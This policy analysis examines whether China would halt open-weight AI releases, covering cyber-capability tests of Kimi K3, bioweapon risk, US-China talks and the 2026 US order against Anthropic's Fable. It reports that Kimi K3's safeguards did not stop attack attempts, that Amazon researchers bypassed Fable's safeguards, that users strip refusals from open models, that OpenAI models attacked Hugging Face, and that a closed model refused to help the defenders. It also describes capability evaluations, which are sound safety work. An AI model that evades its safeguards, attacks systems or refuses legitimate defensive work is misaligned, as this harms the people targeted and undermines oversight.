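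China's influence in developing countries depends on foreign access to its models. In July 2026, 29 countries founded the World AI Cooperation Organization, which is based in Shanghai and promises to help poorer countries use AI. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that China's bid to write international AI rules would gain little support without its popular models, and that limiting foreign downloads would make the models less appealing. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor whom Cheung and Wang quote, expects countries that adopt the models to accept Chinese technical standards too.

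The numbers are better evidence of the models' popularity than of their influence. Luong counts more than 100,000 modified versions of Qwen on Hugging Face, but anyone can post one, so few may involve a government. consensusdrift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. Of the 40 language-model projects that disclosed their method, 23 built at least partly on an open-weight model. That figure includes open models from every country, so it overstates reliance on China. A government that has downloaded a model can keep using it after a quarrel with Beijing, which makes open weights a weak tool for coercion.

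Open weights also reassure customers who do not trust a Chinese company with their data. Cheung and Wang quote Li Zixuan, a product director at Zhipu, as saying the company had to be open to enter the American market because "people just don't accept your API". Microsoft, for example, offered DeepSeek's R1 through its own cloud, according to People's Daily Online's *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026).

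That route into America may be narrowing. The same article reports that Washington ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek products around the start of November. If the United States and its allies shut out Chinese models altogether, Beijing would lose less by halting releases, though it would still have to consider customers in other countries.

### Xi's speech in Shanghai

Xi Jinping gave his most detailed public speech on AI at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July. *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated* (Sheehan, 2026) reproduces the official English text with notes. In the first of four main points, Xi called on countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing", and he did not mention open source again.

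Second, Xi wanted laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems to keep AI secure and under human control. He returned to risk at the end, calling for constant improvement in measures "to forestall loss of control". Nine days earlier he had told Chinese scientists that AI was increasingly a double-edged sword, which Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) interpreted as a sharper tone.

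Some early coverage focused on Xi's support for open source. Semafor's *Xi Jinping casts himself as leader of new AI world order* (2026) reported that Xi had vowed to challenge American dominance by releasing open-source models. Webster rejects the idea that Xi was increasing his commitment to open weights. The open-source wording dates from a 2017 government plan, before large language models existed, and Chinese leaders routinely emphasize development and security equally. Webster concludes that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance them.

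Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, also thinks Xi restated existing policy. A 2023 Chinese diplomatic initiative contained a very similar line. But Sheehan would have expected a stronger endorsement if Beijing were fully committed to openness, particularly in a speech meant to win over developing countries. He thinks the saying about adapting to changes may hint that the policy could change with the technology.

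Other specialists differ on how much regulation will follow. Kristy Loke, who studies China's AI governance and wrote part of the collection by Graylin and colleagues, sees openness as a long-term commitment and thinks a blanket ban is unlikely. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China agrees that Xi is not ready to abandon open source, but she predicts in DigiChina's *Forum* that there will be more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish.

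The October draft fits Webster's and Schaefer's views best because it combines openness with a means of control. But it is milder than Schaefer predicted, since it requires no capability test.

"Loss of control" is also ambiguous. In Chinese policy it can mean an AI system escaping human control, but Sheehan notes that it has also referred to industrial systems going wrong, and that the related word "controllable" once meant state control over technology. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies points out in the same DigiChina collection that the restrictions under discussion in July might have been meant to stop know-how from leaking abroad. An official could therefore quote the speech to justify stopping a release on several grounds, or quote its line on open source to justify allowing one.

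### Cyberattacks and the Kimi K3 tests

Cyberattacks are the danger most likely to change Beijing's policy, because open models are improving quickly at them and officials already worry about American hacking tools. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American governments' testing institutes, gives the best public evidence of what a leading Chinese model could do that summer.

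They used two tests. ExploitBench gives a model 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome and measures how far it gets in turning each into a working attack. The Last Ones is a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into completely, about 20 hours of work for a human expert. The table's zero for GLM-5.2 on full exploits comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

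| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Best American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws exploited to run any code the attacker chose, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average progress through the network attack, out of 32 steps | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks, out of 10 attempts | 1 | None reported | 6 and 7 |

Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models but ahead of GLM-5.2, which was the strongest open model for hacking a month earlier. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The testers concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. Real networks may be harder to attack, because the simulated one had no active defenders and was built with a route for the attacker. The testers also turned off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers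 would get less help from them than the testers did.

These results make the release easier for Beijing to defend. The United States, its most capable adversary, gained little from Kimi K3 because it already had better models. Webster adds that a dangerous attacker also needs skill and computing power, and that China was vulnerable before these models existed. Open models can also help defenders. Loke reports that when OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 in its defence after an American closed model refused to help.

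Criminals are a bigger problem, since they may have no access to an American model that lacks safeguards. A Chinese model as capable as Mythos, which Anthropic at first offered only to organisations it trusted, could help them attack Chinese hospitals or banks. If they used it against other countries, China's reputation would suffer. Webster compares the possible blame to the recriminations over Covid.

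The gap in cyber capabilities between open and closed models narrowed in 2026, according to the British institute's findings in *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026). In October, Epoch AI estimated the gap at six to seven months. With that lag, open models would match October's best closed models in about April or May 2027. The ministries may still be finishing the new Catalogue then, so they could reconsider automatic licences before the final rules take effect.

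Being behind American developers also gives Beijing some warning. Chinese experts told Webster that the Americans would probably encounter any extraordinary danger first. If an American model helped someone break into a power grid in June, and Chinese open models were six months behind in that ability, officials would have until about December to block similar Chinese models or require changes. But if nobody noticed the danger until months after the American model came out, a Chinese model with the same ability might already be public.

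### Biological weapons and political dissent

A model that helped someone make a biological weapon could cause a sudden change of policy. Webster thinks even a laboratory demonstration might persuade China's leaders to act. Some legal scholars have already proposed banning the release of models with such abilities, but Graylin's contacts close to the regulators paid comparatively little attention to this kind of misuse. Triolo found that China's safety researchers were beginning to take it more seriously. Officials therefore seem unlikely to halt open releases over biological risk without an incident or a convincing test.

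Webster stresses that Beijing would have options besides stopping open releases. Developers could remove dangerous material from the training data or train a model to refuse harmful requests, though users of an open model can undo the refusals. Removing the data should work better, since a user would have to find the missing knowledge and teach it to the model. Beijing could require developers to remove the data and still allow open releases.

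Political dissent is much less likely to prompt Beijing to restrict open releases. Webster argues that officials are confident in their control of China's internet, probably with good reason. Users must verify their identities to reach large audiences on Chinese platforms, and the state watches those platforms closely. The most capable models can also require millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run.

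The hardware argument is the weakest part of this, because small models run on ordinary computers and are good enough to write political material. Users can also remove a model's political training. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided. But a dissident who can write a thousand leaflets with a model still has to distribute them without being caught. Halting Chinese releases would also do little to help the censors, since people could use an American open model instead.

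### A Chinese lead

Beijing has little reason to withhold models from a rival that has better ones. An engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that few people have enough computing power to threaten China with the largest open models, and that the United States, which has enough, already has stronger models. This argument would no longer hold if a Chinese model took a clear lead, because publishing its weights would give American companies and intelligence agencies something they could not build themselves.

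A lead in one field has not been enough to stop an open release. Kimi K3 overtook Anthropic's Fable 5 on a web design leaderboard within a day of its launch, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), and Moonshot still published the weights. Beijing would probably care much more about a lead in cyberattacks or in automating AI research.

The company might close such a model before any official asked, for the same commercial reasons as Alibaba. Schaefer notes that rising training costs make this more tempting. Beijing would need to order a halt only if the company still wanted to give the model away.

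### Bargaining with Washington

China could also offer to limit open releases as part of a deal with the United States. Since releases are public, the promise would be easy to check. In return, Beijing could ask for access to advanced chips or for the removal of Chinese companies from American sanctions and export-control lists. Removal from the lists was the request Graylin heard most often in Shanghai.

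No such deal came out of the autumn talks. Xi met President Trump in Washington on 25 September, and the two governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said there were "no specific new AI developments" (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*).

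In a speech before the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue involved no commitment to slow AI development.

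Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI at their Shenzhen meeting, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's statement that the leaders also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The reported results include no limit on open weights. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved.

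Trump is also an unlikely partner for a deal on releases. In Shenzhen he opposed global AI rules while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Washington can restrict Chinese models in its own market without giving Beijing anything in return. The new incident channel could affect releases sooner than a formal agreement would. If American officials used it to warn that a Chinese model had helped attackers, Beijing might hold back that developer's next release without announcing a change of policy.

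## Whether a halt would be obeyed and what it would reach

If an attack or a warning did change Beijing's mind, the leading Chinese developers would probably stop publishing their strongest models within days. Keeping the halt going for a year would be harder, because more companies would learn to build such models and staff would have more chances to leak one. No order could affect weights that people have already downloaded. The power to order a halt also wouldn't make a Chinese promise to other countries believable, since the same leaders could end the halt whenever they liked.

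### One order, three companies

Suppose that in early 2027 the central leadership tells developers not to publish new weights for any model stronger than Kimi K3.1 Pro. This case is hypothetical, and no source reports a plan for such an order. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* reports that the Ministry of Commerce led the 2026 talks on foreign access to advanced models, so the ministry would probably deliver the order to the largest developers.

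At DeepSeek, officials would need to speak only to Liang Wenfeng, who controls nearly all the votes. If he refused, they could hold up the company's Shanghai listing or the permits for its data centre in Inner Mongolia without mentioning the model. If they treated an upload as a breach of export rules, the ministry could bar DeepSeek from exporting technology for up to three years, and the people responsible might be unable to leave China. If DeepSeek obeyed, it would lose goodwill among foreign developers and the free use of other people's hardware to run its newest models, but Liang would probably accept those losses.

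He would still have lawful ways to reach foreign users. DeepSeek could sell API access, which the October draft leaves outside the export rules, and publish weaker models. It could also describe its methods in a paper, as it did for R1. But the draft exempts only technology that is already public, so a detailed new paper might count as an export.

Outsiders might not notice a halt at DeepSeek for months. Nearly five months passed between the release of V3.2 on 1 December 2025 and the V4 preview in late April 2026, with no known order to explain the gap. At other developers, a halt would look the same as a delay caused by a chip shortage for several months. Radar Digital's *US restrictions delay Z.ai and Moonshot AI models* (2026) reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K4 may slip to 2027 because of restrictions on advanced chips and new protections against distillation (training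 one model on another's answers). Moonshot estimates that the interval between its major releases could double.

Alibaba would have the least to lose by obeying. Qwen4-Max is already closed, so the company would only have to keep it and its successor closed. Refusing could bring another regulatory campaign like the one it went through from 2020 to 2023. Alibaba could still publish small models, and under the draft rules it might get automatic licences to run a restricted model on its own cloud servers abroad. The only visible change would be that it never released another open flagship like Qwen3.8-Max. Outsiders would probably learn of the order from an employee, if at all.

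StepFun, a Shanghai startup backed by several city funds, would be less predictable. Central officials can contact it directly, as they reportedly did in April 2026 when they told it not to accept American investment without clearance. Shanghai officials probably know the company better and could threaten to withhold computing vouchers or money for its next funding round. Losing a round would hurt StepFun far more than it would hurt DeepSeek, which reportedly raised about 105 billion yuan in the round it closed in October.

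Yet the order might require nothing of StepFun at first. All its published models are weaker than Kimi K3.1 Pro, so it could lawfully continue to release models below the limit. It might gain foreign users while its larger rivals held back. Its compliance would first be tested when it built a model slightly above the limit and had to decide whether to admit that the model was over. If it then withheld the weights, few people abroad would be waiting for them or ask why.

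### The case for quick compliance

Very few Chinese companies can train a model at this level. Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu have published the strongest ones, and officials could call all four in an afternoon. Their founders, most of their staff and most of their computers are in China. They could comply without redesigning anything, because a manager can cancel the release of a model's weights. Ant stopped its Hong Kong share sale on the day Shanghai suspended its listing, and large companies dropped their Nvidia orders within days.

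An order to all the leading companies to close their models would also remove a commercial reason to resist, since none would lose users to the others. If only Moonshot had to close its models, developers could switch to DeepSeek's, and Moonshot would have good cause to complain. Under a general order, all of the companies could still sell API access, perhaps at higher prices.

The quick registrations by DeepSeek and MiniMax in October are weaker evidence. The post that Stan quotes told AI companies they could carry on business as usual. Registering let the two companies continue publishing, so it shows little about how they would respond to an order to stop.

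### Rivalry between ministries and cities

Officials would also have to agree among themselves. In *Policy Making in China* (1988), a study of Chinese energy projects including the Three Gorges dam, Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg found that ministries and provinces shared authority below the top leadership, and that bodies of equal rank could not give each other binding orders. Officials therefore had to bargain, and one reluctant ministry could delay a project for years. Political scientists call this fragmented authoritarianism. In a 2009 article on Chinese dams, Andrew Mertha showed that journalists and activists could use such divisions to change a policy.

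Companies can also take advantage of disputes between regulators. In November 2009 China's press and publishing regulator ordered NetEase to stop charging players of the American online game World of Warcraft and signing up new ones. The Ministry of Culture publicly said the regulator had exceeded its powers. NetEase kept the game running and received approval the following February. If the Ministry of Commerce alone ordered a halt, the industry ministry, which has promoted open-source software for years, might object in a similar way, and developers could wait until the dispute was settled.

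They would have much less room to wait if Xi Jinping clearly supported the order. He has moved a good deal of authority from ministries to Party commissions since Lieberthal and Oksenberg wrote. In the quarrel over the game, no top leader had publicly taken a side.

Even top-level support doesn't guarantee lasting enforcement. In May 2021 a State Council committee under Vice-Premier Liu He called for a crackdown on bitcoin mining, and several provinces closed their mines. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that China's share of the world's mining fell to zero in July and August but was back to about 22% by September. The estimate relied on the apparent locations of internet connections, which miners can disguise, but it suggests that many miners had gone underground or had never stopped.

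Bitcoin miners can earn money anonymously, but an AI startup usually publishes a model under its own name to attract customers and investors, so one that openly broke the halt would identify itself at once. Local officials could help a startup more by not looking closely at its tests than by defending an open breach. They have only a modest reason to do even that, because a halt would cost their city little.

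### A limit that is hard to measure

An order based on capability would need a test, and developers report different results for the same model. Moonshot's and Alibaba's published scores for Claude Opus 5.5 differ by almost seven points on the same coding test. If the limit for publishing a model were halfway between those scores, Opus would exceed it by only one company's measurement. Officials could run the test themselves, but they would need access to the model before its release, and there is little public evidence that any Chinese testing body can demand that.

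A developer could also publish a model before post-training. The unfinished model might score well below the limit, and outsiders could finish training it in a few weeks. To prevent this, officials would have to estimate how capable others could make the model, which is much harder than measuring what it can already do.

A fixed limit would apply to more companies every year. *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown* (Chang, 2026) describes Chinese developers moving further into very large models, helped by lower costs. Officials could raise the limit as the technology improved. In the October Q&A, the Ministry of Commerce's spokesperson promised to take outdated technologies off the Catalogue. But if the limit rose with the frontier, the halt would only delay publication, because developers could eventually publish each model they had withheld.

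### Foreign affiliates and leaks

A company might try to build its open models abroad. According to the ministry's spokesperson, the draft rules cover a company's foreign activity if it moves restricted technology from China to another country. If StepFun's affiliate in Malaysia trained a model there with local staff and rented chips, a lawyer could argue that the weights were not exported from China because they were created in Malaysia. The draft also offers automatic licences for joint research that uses foreign resources.

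The argument would be weaker if the training methods came from Shanghai, as they almost certainly would. Officials could also question the founder in China, as they questioned the founders of Manus. This route would work best for a company that had moved most of its researchers abroad before Beijing became concerned, but the travel limits and outbound investment rules now make that difficult.

An individual would need only the file and a fast connection. Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week somebody had posted them for anyone to download. A file for Kimi K3.1 Pro would be much larger. With 2.8 trillion parameters stored at four bits each, it would take about three hours to send at one gigabit per second:

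(2.8 × 10^12 × 4 bits) ÷ (10^9 bits per second) = 11,200 seconds

A careful company would notice a transfer of that size, and few employees can copy the whole file. Those who can would risk severe punishment, especially if leaking AI technology became an offence under the 2015 National Security Law. RANE (2026) reports that officials discussed this change. One leak in a year seems possible, but a steady supply of leaked models does not.

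The damage from a leak would depend on why Beijing had ordered the halt. A leaked model has no licence, so large foreign companies would hesitate to build products on it, but criminals would not care. One leak could defeat a halt meant to prevent cyberattacks, but it would matter much less if Beijing's aim was to keep foreign companies from profiting from Chinese models.

### The models already published

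People abroad could keep using and modifying every model published before the order. Hugging Face hosts more than 100,000 modified versions of Qwen, which gives some idea of how many copies officials would have to find, though not of how many people use them. Cheung and Wang note that Singapore's national AI programme built one of its models on Qwen, and an order from Beijing would not oblige the programme to stop using it.

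Those models would gradually become outdated. In early December 2026, the best American open model was 84 days further behind the frontier than Kimi K3.1 Pro. If American open models stay this far behind the frontier, one of them will match Kimi K3.1 Pro in late February 2027. Developers who wanted newer open weights would then have a reason to switch to American models, and China would lose influence abroad even though its old models still worked.

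### The American order to Anthropic

In June 2026, the United States ordered a private company, Anthropic, to cut off access to its best models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after their release. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners for defensive security work. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, required the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those it employed, and gave no details of the security concern.

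Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that it did so within hours. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws. In Anthropic's tests, several weaker models found the same flaws, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, which the American order did not cover.

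Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department let a list of organisations use Mythos again on 26 June. The department withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls.

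The episode shows that a government need not be a party-state to command a private AI developer. Anthropic obeyed a secret letter that it considered mistaken and whose legal basis was doubtful. The Commerce Department often sends private letters of this kind to chip exporters, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Gizmodo reports that a former adviser to the department wrote on X that the letter was so badly drafted that it might not restrict chatbot access at all.

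The difference from China lies more in what happened next. Anthropic announced the order and its disagreement the same day. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, and a company sued over it on 23 June, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. Between those dates, House members questioned the department about it in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). A Chinese developer might comply just as quickly, but would be very unlikely to denounce the order publicly, and a court would be unlikely to help it.

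Washington's informal pressure on AI companies had mixed results. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said officials first asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw Fable, and the company refused. If so, officials needed a formal order to make it comply. But Sobhan reports that OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners when the government asked, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, complained about the process.

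The case also concerned access to models on a company's own servers. Washington would have more trouble banning an open release, because its export rules exempt software that is already widely available. Harvard Law Review links this exemption to constitutional protection of free access to information. Chinese developers have no comparable protection if the Ministry of Commerce treats publication as a banned export.

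### Ordering a halt and promising one

A government that can order a halt may still be unable to convince other countries that the halt will last. Economists call this the problem of credible commitment. Douglass North and Barry Weingast give a classic example in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989). English kings had struggled to borrow because nobody could make them repay. After the revolution of 1688, Parliament controlled taxation and could make the Crown repay its debts, so lenders trusted its promises and lent it much more.

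China's leaders face few such limits. Suppose they promised Washington that Chinese developers would withhold models above a certain capability in return for advanced chips. Developers would continue training, and within a few months several might have finished models on their servers. Another telephone call could end the halt, and the companies could publish all those models that day. American officials would see the breach immediately, but by then anyone could download the files. If Beijing instead let a developer pass its weights privately to a friendly government, American officials might never find out.

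Beijing has quickly changed course on export controls before. On 9 October 2025, it announced new controls, including some on rare earths, according to Cui's *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls*. On 7 November, after talks with Washington, it suspended six of its announcements until 10 November 2026. CTILS's *Chambers Global Practice Guides* nevertheless advised companies to keep following the suspended rules because Beijing had not abolished them. That advice was sensible, and a foreign government should be equally cautious about a suspended programme of open releases.

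American promises have a similar weakness, since Lutnick could bring back the controls he had just lifted. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* argues that only an act of Congress would bind the next administration as well as this one. A Chinese statute would be less reassuring because the Communist Party leads both the legislature and the courts. A deal would be more credible if breaking it carried a heavy penalty. For example, Washington could approve chip sales every three months and stop them as soon as a prohibited model was released, though this would not undo the release.

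Developing countries have to judge whether to trust China's promise to keep sharing its models. They do not need to trust Beijing for models already published, because they can keep the files whatever it decides, but they have no guarantee of getting the next one.
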